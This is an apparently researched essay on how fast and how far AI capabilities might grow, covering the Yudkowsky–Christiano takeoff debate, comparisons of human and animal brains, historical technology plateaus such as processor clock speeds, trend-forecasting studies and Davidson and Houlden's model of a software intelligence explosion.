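Yudkowsky responds that people built nuclear power plants with brains that had evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another. Whatever natural selection favored, a fairly small change to an ape's brain made people capable in many fields at once, so designs with such broad ability exist and AI developers could come across one.

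*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post on LessWrong, divides Christiano's reply into two claims and gives each a rough probability. It gives 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If Christiano needed both claims and they were independent, he would have a 15% chance of being right. The post nevertheless reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the argument leaves out most of what matters to the question. Commenters objected that Christiano only needs people to be selecting for the right thing, not to find every simple improvement.

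A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares human evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra after years of learning other mathematics. The student learns it much faster than a beginner would, so a graph of algebra skill alone seems to show a sudden leap, even though the student had been learning mathematics steadily all along.

But culture might be useless to most animals and then become valuable quite suddenly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before it is lost. At 95% it passes through about twenty, so a small improvement in memory or social skill could double how long knowledge survives. AI might reach a similar threshold. Another commenter replied that skills differ in difficulty, since catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. Even if each skill has a sharp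 threshold, the number of skills a species can pass on might grow smoothly.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a different reason to expect no such leap. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die. Language and teaching let humans pass on much more of what they learned, and their abilities rose sharply. AI developers can already save and copy whatever a model has learned, so there is no similar barrier whose removal would cause a leap.

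Experience with language models so far favours Christiano. They were useful for writing and programming while still much worse at both than professionals, whereas no animal was ever half as good as a human at engineering. But developers can overlook things too, because they train AI on what they know how to measure. Models are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at judging research proposals, as one would expect if developers had neglected judgment the way natural selection neglected culture. If someone found a cheap way to train judgment, AI could still improve at it suddenly.

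### Is a human brain just a large ape brain?

If humans are cleverer than chimpanzees mainly because they have bigger brains, developers might get similar gains by building bigger models. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made this easier to study by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in a sample of the liquid. Her method gives a count of about 71 million neurons for a mouse. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for a chimpanzee, 33 billion for a gorilla and 86 billion for a human. A human therefore has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, which has about 400 times as many as a mouse.

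The human brain also has about the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group concludes in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that it is "not extraordinary within primates" apart from its number of neurons. Doubling the mass of a primate's brain roughly doubles the number of neurons, but in rodents it adds only 60%, because their neurons get larger as their brains grow. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 for ours.

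Still, the human brain differs from a chimpanzee's in more than size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Neuron counts also don't measure how the neurons are connected. Yudkowsky thinks better design explains most of the human lead. Organ size can evolve quickly, so if enlarging the *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner.

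Elephants show that the total number of neurons isn't a good measure of intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant may need so many to operate its trunk. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in humans. The researchers conclude that neurons in the cortex matter most. That's plausible, but they examined only one elephant. They had also previously proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, which would have put the elephant far ahead of us, and it is easy to find a measure that ranks humans first when you already believe they are the most intelligent.

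At the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the effective compute behind AI triples about every six months. It has tripled many times already, and no single tripling has produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Effective compute isn't equivalent to a number of neurons, so this is only weak evidence against forecasts that attribute that difference mainly to a tripling of brain size and expect the same rule to hold for AI.

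### What limits brains, and whether it limits AI

Some biological arguments also point to a low ceiling. Brains get slower and use more energy as they grow, and Scientific American describes several reasons why humans may not be able to evolve much greater intelligence.

Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, and they take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. Wiring also takes up a greater share of the space in larger brains. Brains need a lot of energy too. A human adult's brain is 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest. Great apes have to look for food for up to eight hours a day to support a large body and 20 to 40 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks humans could support 86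 billion only because they learned to cook, which lets the body get more calories out of food.

Smaller neurons would save space and shorten the distances signals travel, but they would also be less reliable. Neurons produce signals by opening channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. In a fibre thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked on these calculations, doesn't expect a hard limit on intelligence. He thinks each addition to the brain would more likely bring less benefit than the last.

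The limits on animal brains are mostly limits on what evolution can do with living cells inside a skull. A neuron can fire only about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky calculates that an ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion sequential steps in a day. Computers also don't have to fit through a birth canal or run on the energy an animal can get from foraging. They have their own problems with heat, noise and moving data, and transistors become unreliable when they are small enough. But engineers can change the materials or start again with a different design, which evolution can't do.

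Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks the brain is nonetheless a good guide, because it is close to the most efficient design for the work it does. If that is right, AI that matches the brain's efficiency will have little left to gain from better design, and a sudden takeoff becomes less likely. Cannell thinks humans have a standard primate brain that evolution enlarged, along with a longer childhood, and he attributes the rest of the human lead to language. He notes that elephants and whales have room for much bigger brains, yet their numbers of neurons and synapses levelled off within about an order of magnitude of ours. He also suggests that people have more neurons than a lifetime of experience can train. He bases this on a rule that AI developers use to balance a language model's size against the amount of text it learns from.

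Critics doubt that a rule for language models applies to people. Nobody knows how much text is equivalent to twenty years of seeing and hearing, and any estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Even if the rule does apply, it suggests that a brain our size would benefit from more experience than a human lifetime provides. A model can get more experience, since it can learn from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

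Chess is a good reason to doubt that the brain is efficient at everything. Yudkowsky points out that the program Rybka played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second. By one crude estimate, the brain performs ten million billion, over three million times as many. Kasparov's brain evolved for other things and could apply only a little of its power to chess. Scientists may likewise be able to apply only a little of their brains' power to science, in which case AI could be much more efficient than people at research even if it never matches the brain's efficiency at seeing or walking.

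A system can also be far more capable than the brain without being more efficient, if it is bigger. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Cannell agrees that technology can surpass biology this way, as a jet outflies a bird by burning far more fuel. His argument is therefore much better evidence against a sudden takeoff than against AI ending up far above humans.

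### Alexander's mouse and Einstein

Comparisons with animals make the range of human ability look tiny, but chess programs took about half a century to cross it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) looks for an explanation that fits both facts. Alexander considers Grace's point about harmful mutations, but thinks it doesn't explain why differences between people should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. He then considers three other explanations.

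One explanation is that brains are built for tasks such as moving through trees and have to improvise when they play chess. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer can only run Minecraft, so she has to do her homework on an extremely slow calculator built out of Minecraft blocks. People would then vary widely at chess because some can use much more of their brain's power for it than others. But human drivers also vary widely, even though driving depends on vision and movement, for which brains are well adapted.

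Another possibility is that humans are so far ahead of other animals that even the differences between people are large by comparison. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same pace, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. This would explain the slow progress in chess, but it is also worrying. If evolution could produce such a huge gain so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once somebody has the right design, just as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding hydrogen.

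Alexander tests this idea with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimpanzee is closer to the mouse if one subtracts the scores, but closer to the human if one divides them. The quotient is also unreliable, since capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes but are less intelligent. Neuron counts offer a little more support for a wide human range. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, describes three studies in which the number of neurons in the cortex varied by 100% or more between individuals. That isn't much less than the threefold difference between the average human and chimpanzee brain. But among people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, so it explains about 9% of the variation.

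Alexander's remaining idea is that AI is far above humans at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so it spends a long time in the human range on average. Later evidence fits this idea best. In the same year that AI proved theorems mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, METR's staff found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

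Alexander was surprised that such uneven abilities so often averaged out within the human range. A commenter suggested that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. Nobody organises a spreadsheet contest, because the computer would win, or a contest in political charm, because it would lose. If that's right, slow crossings of the human range are partly a result of which tasks people chose to record.

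### One civilisation and many kinds of mind

Humans are the only species to have built a technological civilisation. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone studying how it evolved must live on a planet where it did. People could therefore easily underestimate how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

Yudkowsky explains the effect with a story about lockpickers, based on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks take no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, and the successes are spread fairly evenly over the five hours. Similarly, if evolution had to take several extremely unlikely steps to produce humans, we should expect them to be spread across the history of life.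 Such a step is unlikely to have fallen in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, though the origin of life or of complex cells could have been far harder than it looks.

This removes one source of bias but leaves another, because writers on AI chose the human lineage for its extraordinary outcome. Chimpanzees, elephants and crows had the same few million years to evolve, and none of them made a similar leap in capability. A forecaster who used all large-brained animals as the reference class would conclude that intelligence nearly always levels off well below the point where it can build a civilisation.

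Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same animals. If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, he argues, other species would have had time to catch up, and humans would have close rivals. Poison shows this pattern, since many species are poisonous and none is far more so than all the rest. But humans did have close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. Humans may lack close rivals today only because they outcompeted them.

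Animals also probably can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Crows and their relatives seem to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, though their brains are far smaller (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*). Bats interpret sonar better than people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that combining such abilities into an overall score requires deciding how much each one counts, and that equally reasonable choices would produce different rankings. And if humans owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, as Pothos and Widdows think, the Moon landing is a poor measure of how much cleverer one person is than one chimpanzee.

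A forecast that AI will end up as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees means little without a specified task. On the oddity problem, the best humans learned more than nine times as fast as chimpanzees, so an AI with the same lead over those humans would need about 15 trials to learn it. In nuclear physics, chimpanzees score zero, so there is no ratio to extrapolate.

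## Past technologies and where their progress stopped

Many technologies have performance records going back decades, and engineers usually know why progress slowed. These records can therefore suggest when and why AI might level off, which comparisons with animal brains cannot. The standard pattern is an S-curve. Progress speeds up once developers have solved the early problems and the technology attracts researchers and money, then slows as the technology approaches a limit or companies invest in something else. Aircraft and computer processors have levelled off on some measures, but solar power kept growing long after forecasters expected it to slow.

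### Why AI might follow an S-curve

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that fast growth usually ends, so anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs strong evidence. Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require growth to stay fast for a long time. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

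Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

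Computer chips are the closest case to AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the progress from a given amount of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the doubling continued only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

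A single slow step can also hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the process becomes only ten times faster. AI might write code in seconds and still be held up by mines, power stations and chip factories. Chips also face physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes the chip harder to cool.

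Thorstad also argues that more computing power brings surprisingly little extra ability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The computing power behind chess programs and weather forecasts grew exponentially, while their performance improved only linearly. However, whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential improvement in the odds of winning.

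These are good reasons to doubt that AI will grow explosively through many orders of magnitude, but they don't show where it will stop. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Diminishing returns also don't necessarily cause a plateau. Chips kept improving for four decades because the industry put in more effort, and AI might supply the extra effort itself.

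The forum post *rebooting the singularity* discusses a reply to critics such as Thorstad, which the poster wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research. The post uses the example of copying a talented researcher called Ava, and it led to a debate about how much such copies would add. A company that keeps hiring people eventually has to take less able ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original. A commenter replied that the copies would share the same blind spots, so each new one would add less than the last. The copies would probably help more with running many experiments at once than with thinking of unusual ones.

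*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, another forum post, predicts that AI will level off at the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. Its author expected AI to slow down soon because Moore's law was ending and models had already learned from much of the best text. Algorithms would also run out of room for improvement. Sorting methods, for example, improved most between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and only slightly after that.

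AI has kept improving since then, partly because developers found other things to train on, such as problems whose answers a computer can check. One commenter had pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must be possible. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. That weakens the comparison with people, but the author still treated the limits of one way of training AI as limits on AI in general.

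### What stopped aircraft and processor speeds

The speed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about people who predict plateaus too early, describes several generations of engines behind that record. Each kind improved until it neared its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. Progress ended when the last kind reached its limit and nobody would pay for a successor.

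The physical limit applied only to those engines. The rocket-powered X-15, launched from a larger aircraft, had already flown at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967. Few customers needed to travel that fast. Even Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, went out of service in 2003, and airlines have flown more slowly since. To predict this plateau, a forecaster would have needed to know both how fast the engines could go and how much governments and airlines would pay for speed. AI could stall in the same way if the next improvement requires an expensive new method and investors have lost interest.

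Processor clock speed is a better test of whether understanding the mechanism helps forecasters, because the industry published its expectations. A processor works in time with a clock, so a faster clock lets it do more steps per second. For decades, engineers shrank transistors and lowered the voltage together, which made chips faster without using more power. This stopped working around 2004, when clock speeds had reached a few billion ticks per second.

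The cause was leaking current. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage reaches a threshold, but a little current gets through even when it is off. Each time engineers lower the threshold by a tenth of a volt, the leak grows about tenfold. Once the leak became too large, they could no longer lower the threshold, so they had to stop lowering the supply voltage too. Switching power is proportional to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so once the voltage stopped falling, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter.

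Specialists had anticipated this. The engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues warned about the leak in 1974, in the paper that explained why smaller transistors worked so well. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors expected it to remain manageable until about 2004. The 1999 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint plan, described a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition changed the possible date to 2003.

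Yet the same roadmaps contained very optimistic figures for clock speed. Until 2000, they projected that it would double with each generation of chips. Smaller transistors provided a factor of about 1.4, and engineers got another 1.4 by dividing the processor's work into shorter stages. In 2001 the industry accepted that the stages couldn't get much shorter, but in 2005 it still projected that clock speeds would rise by about 17% a year until 2022. In 2007, after the stall, it cut the figure to 8% and added the total power a chip can use to its list of limits. By 2011 the figure was about 4%, on a slightly different measure. Over 15 years, growth of 17% a year multiplies clock speed by about eleven, 8% by about three, and 4% by less than two.

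The industry described these numbers as targets, so they may reflect ambition more than poor judgment. Still, knowing the mechanism helped people predict when and why the stall would come much more than how fast chips would be afterwards. It didn't help them predict which problems engineers would solve. Current was also leaking through the thin insulating layer inside each transistor, and Intel began selling chips with a better insulator in 2007. But nobody fixed the other leak well enough for voltages to keep falling at the old pace.

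Computing as a whole kept improving after clock speeds levelled off around 2004. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This suits AI well, because much of the calculation in training a model can run at the same time. A forecaster who judged AI's hardware by clock speed would have predicted a plateau from 2004, well before most of the growth in the computing power used for AI.

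### Plateaus that forecasters predicted too early

Solar power is the best-known case. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that annual solar installations would soon stop growing, but they kept growing. Panels kept getting cheaper, which probably opened up new markets faster than the old ones filled. In 2013 prices, a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013.

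*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also describes how the UN kept predicting that countries' falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. The decline may recently have stopped in South Korea. World population growth, Thorstad's example, slowed because birth rates kept falling. In 2024 the UN lowered its population forecast and expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, reports that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly announced a maximum, and the record passed these limits on average about five years after they were published. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at about 65 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

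In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. Many of the earlier gains came from preventing childhood deaths. Once nearly all children survive, further gains have to come from keeping old people alive, which adds fewer years per person. Someone who understood this had a good reason to expect a slowdown, even though every maximum named in the past had proved wrong.

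The examples in the essay on sigmoids were chosen because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Correct forecasts, such as the one that aircraft would stop getting faster, don't become famous graphs. The examples do show that a trend can continue for decades after it starts to look unsustainable, and that knowing growth must end someday does little to help predict when.

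### When one method replaces another

The history of airspeed before 1976 is an example of stacked S-curves. As propeller aircraft approached their limit, jets started a new curve, and the overall record kept rising. Progress seems to be ending if you look only at one type of aircraft as it nears its limit. Someone who looks only at the overall record may see no slowdown until there is no new method to take over.

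Even the limit of a single method can be hard to identify. The management researcher Clayton Christensen studied computer disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). He found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different companies. Some manufacturers got far more performance from an old component than rivals who had decided it had reached its limit. Christensen suggested that progress sometimes stopped because a company expected it to stop and moved its engineers to other work. Forecasts can also keep a trend going. Gordon Moore thought Moore's law had led chip companies to invest enough to fulfil it.

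Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) and found that most did not follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed the same for long periods and then jumped. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once. LCD monitors passed cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, then fell behind, and took the lead for good in 2001.

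In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared how well several models forecast the progress of 25 technologies, including lamps, printers and car batteries. They hid the last five years of data and used each model to predict those years from past performance alone.

| Model | Typical error (logarithmic scale) | Typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
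| Flat stretches with occasional jumps | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |

Assuming no progress for five years gave slightly better forecasts than fitting an S-curve and much better forecasts than fitting an exponential. But when the researchers gave the models more information, such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential model's error fell to 0.30 and the S-curve's rose to 0.31, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether progress follows an exponential or an S-curve. The data also came from products on sale, which improve in jumps even if progress in the laboratory is smooth.

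The lengths of the flat stretches are more useful for judging whether AI has plateaued. In the model, the average wait between improvements was about two years for inkjet printers, under four for LED lamps and nearly twenty for incandescent bulbs. A technology that hasn't improved for two years may have reached its limit, or it may be between jumps. AI has recently improved much faster than any of these technologies, so two years without improvement would be more surprising, but it wouldn't prove that AI had reached a ceiling.

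### How well trends predict the future

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a much simpler method and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that a technology's cost would keep falling at its recent average rate, with random good and bad years along the way. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, their basic model is

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*,

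where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. The model has no ceiling. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look.

If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of changes, the variance of the forecast error after *t* years is *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. A forecaster using five years of changes would predict about a 150-fold fall over ten years. The one-standard-deviation range is about 40-fold to 550-fold, even if the underlying trend never changes.

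Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available in past years. The errors were about as large as the theory predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. Costs were also less predictable in technologies that improved faster. If that applies to AI, its rapid progress is a reason to widen the forecast range in both directions.

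A forecaster could instead base the trend on effort. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that is right, a technology stops improving when people stop making it, however many years go by. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds experience curves only slightly more accurate than trends over time. The two methods also tended to be wrong about the same technologies and in the same direction. Production and time usually rise together, so the data can't easily separate their effects. This leaves open what would happen to AI if investment stopped growing.

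### How the choice of cases changes the forecast

Whether progress stopped often depends on how broadly one defines the technology.

| Component or method | What happened to it | Wider function | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Stalled around 2004 | Computing power of a chip | Kept growing, with several processors per chip |
| Cathode-ray monitors | Lost to LCDs in 2001 | Screen resolution | Kept improving |
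| Propeller aircraft | Approached their speed limit | Top speed of aircraft | Rose with jets, then stopped in 1976 |

A forecaster who uses components as the reference class will expect AI to level off fairly soon, because most components do. Training on human text is one such component, and it could stop producing gains while AI continues to improve through reinforcement learning or some untried approach. Large language models as a whole are more like the jet engine, a method that another method might replace. Their function is to do intellectual work, and functions usually outlast the methods used to perform them. Much of the disagreement about past technologies arises because some people look at methods and others look at functions.

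The function a technology serves is a better basis for comparison than its method when forecasting how capable AI will eventually become, because customers care about the work, not how the machine does it. But progress in a function can also stall, as it did with airspeed, and a new method may take decades to arrive. The limits of current methods matter more for a forecast of the next three years.

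The sample of technologies matters just as much. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. These included crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. Dropping them made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it means the results show how predictable progress is in such technologies, not how likely a new technology is to be one of them. A forecaster in the 1950s who put nuclear power in the same class as solar panels would have expected both to get much cheaper.

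The filter also used each technology's whole record, including years that the tests then treated as unknown. A technology that improved briefly and then stalled could have been dropped because of the stall. Farmer and Lafond found that removing various technologies from the data barely changed their results, but that check can't show the effect of cases that were never in the sample. They had collected whatever records were available, and people may be more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed. Much of their chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so any later plateau in those chemicals would not appear.

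## Limits to efficiency estimated from algorithmic progress

AI has its own performance record, as aircraft, chips and solar panels do. Each year, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of AI ability because they find better algorithms and training data. The amount they need can't fall forever, because no software will make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. An estimate of how much more efficient AI software can become therefore also gives a ceiling for AI on fixed hardware.

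The most detailed estimate is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. They try to work out how far AI software could improve before it had no room left to do so, in a scenario where AI has just taken over all the research at an AI company and the company buys no more chips. Better AI does better research, which leads to still better AI. Forecasters call rapid progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

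### From a human lifetime to a ceiling

The estimate's baseline is the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning (10¹⁵ a second for some 30 years). Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers will use 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI that can automate AI research, and that this AI will then need about as much computing power as a human expert to do the same work. It would have used 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the job, so software would have to improve by four orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Because both operation counts are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen the range to between two and six orders of magnitude.

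They call this a toy calculation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations and grow about fivefold a year, so they would reach 10²⁸ in roughly three years. If AI automates research before then, with a smaller training run, the gap to human efficiency will be narrower. The figure for the brain is no more certain. Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's speed, in the comparison with chess programs, was ten times higher, and using it would shrink the gap by one order of magnitude.

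Human learning isn't the most efficient kind possible, either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times | Calculation from a rule measured on language models |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Rough count of the hours people spend on learning their job |
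| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Guess, prompted by known differences between people |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

None of these gains was measured directly. The largest comes from the rule that Cannell applied to the brain, which calls for about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. If the rule held for brains, which is as doubtful here as in Cannell's argument, a smaller network trained on more data could match a human brain using about 4.5 OOMs less computation.

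The other gains have plausible explanations but no firm numbers. A synapse adjusts only in response to its neighbours, whereas a training program can adjust a whole artificial network at once. Copies of an AI could also share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't explain why the efficiency gain from a better learning algorithm should be limited to 30 times rather than 3,000.

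Multiplying the low ends of the seven ranges gives about four OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed too high and that some gains might be counted twice, so they lowered the top of the range to ten. That reduction of four OOMs is as large as their central estimate of the gap between AI and human learning efficiency. They estimate that AI is two to six OOMs below human efficiency and that the ceiling is four to ten above it, which puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above current AI.

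They describe the distance to the ceiling as partly guesswork and single it out as an especially uncertain input to their forecast. The estimate is still useful because it breaks one very large unknown into parts that people can dispute separately. But the range of 6 to 16 reflects what a few people found reasonable, and the true figure could easily lie outside it.

### How progress slows on the way to the ceiling

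A ceiling doesn't by itself say how fast AI will approach it. For that, Davidson and Houlden use a standard model of economic growth in which progress comes from research but ideas get harder to find. *S* is the level of AI software, *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and *C* is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. With ^ marking a power, the model is

yearly increase in *S* = *a* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

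*R* = (*bL*)^*α* × (*cC*)^(1 − *α*)

*L* = *dS*.

*R* is the total research input, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants that set the starting speed. *λ* is below 1 because people or AIs working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. A higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and *α* is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. The third equation feeds better software back into research. Since AI does the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much thinking.

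Two combinations of these numbers determine what happens: *p* = *λα* and *r* = *λα*/*β*. The second, *r*, is the return to research, or how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress speeds up. If it is below 1, they get longer. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, so each doubling would at first take about 3% less time than the last.

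If *r* stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. In the model, *r* therefore falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up until *r* falls to 1, then slows down. An *r* that starts at 1.2 reaches 1 after one sixth of the doublings, while an *r* that starts at 2.4 takes seven twelfths of them.

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, one OOM counts as one year of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress. They assume that software has been doubling every three months, so each year of AI progress equals eight doublings. The median ceiling of 11 OOMs is therefore 11 years of AI progress away, or 88 software doublings.

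A "doubling" here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden think a doubling of training efficiency is worth two of these, because it makes the AI more capable as well as cheaper. Half of a tenfold yearly gain, on a log scale, is a factor of 3.2, while they assume training efficiency doubles every six months, which is a factor of 4 per year. This mismatch is small compared with the uncertainty about the ceiling.

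With these conversions, the peak pace of software progress depends heavily on the starting value of *r*. Suppose that automating research makes progress eight times faster at first, which is the paper's median. The pace then peaks about a third above that initial speed if *r* starts at 1.2, and at more than 50 times that speed if *r* starts at 2.4.

The plateau in this model also comes well before the ceiling. With the median values, progress falls back to its pre-automation pace after about 48 of the 88 doublings, between two and three years in. By about the 62nd, a single doubling takes a decade. AI would seem to have levelled off six to eight OOMs above where it started, although the ceiling was at 11. Progress would have slowed because ideas had become too hard to find with the chips available, so buying more chips could end the plateau.

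All of this assumes that *r* falls linearly, a convenient choice with no evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might drop much sooner, perhaps because the remaining improvements need huge experiments, or they might not drop much until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

### How much progress the model predicts

To allow for the uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges: 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, 0.15 to 0.6 for *p* and 6 to 16 OOMs for the ceiling.

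| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

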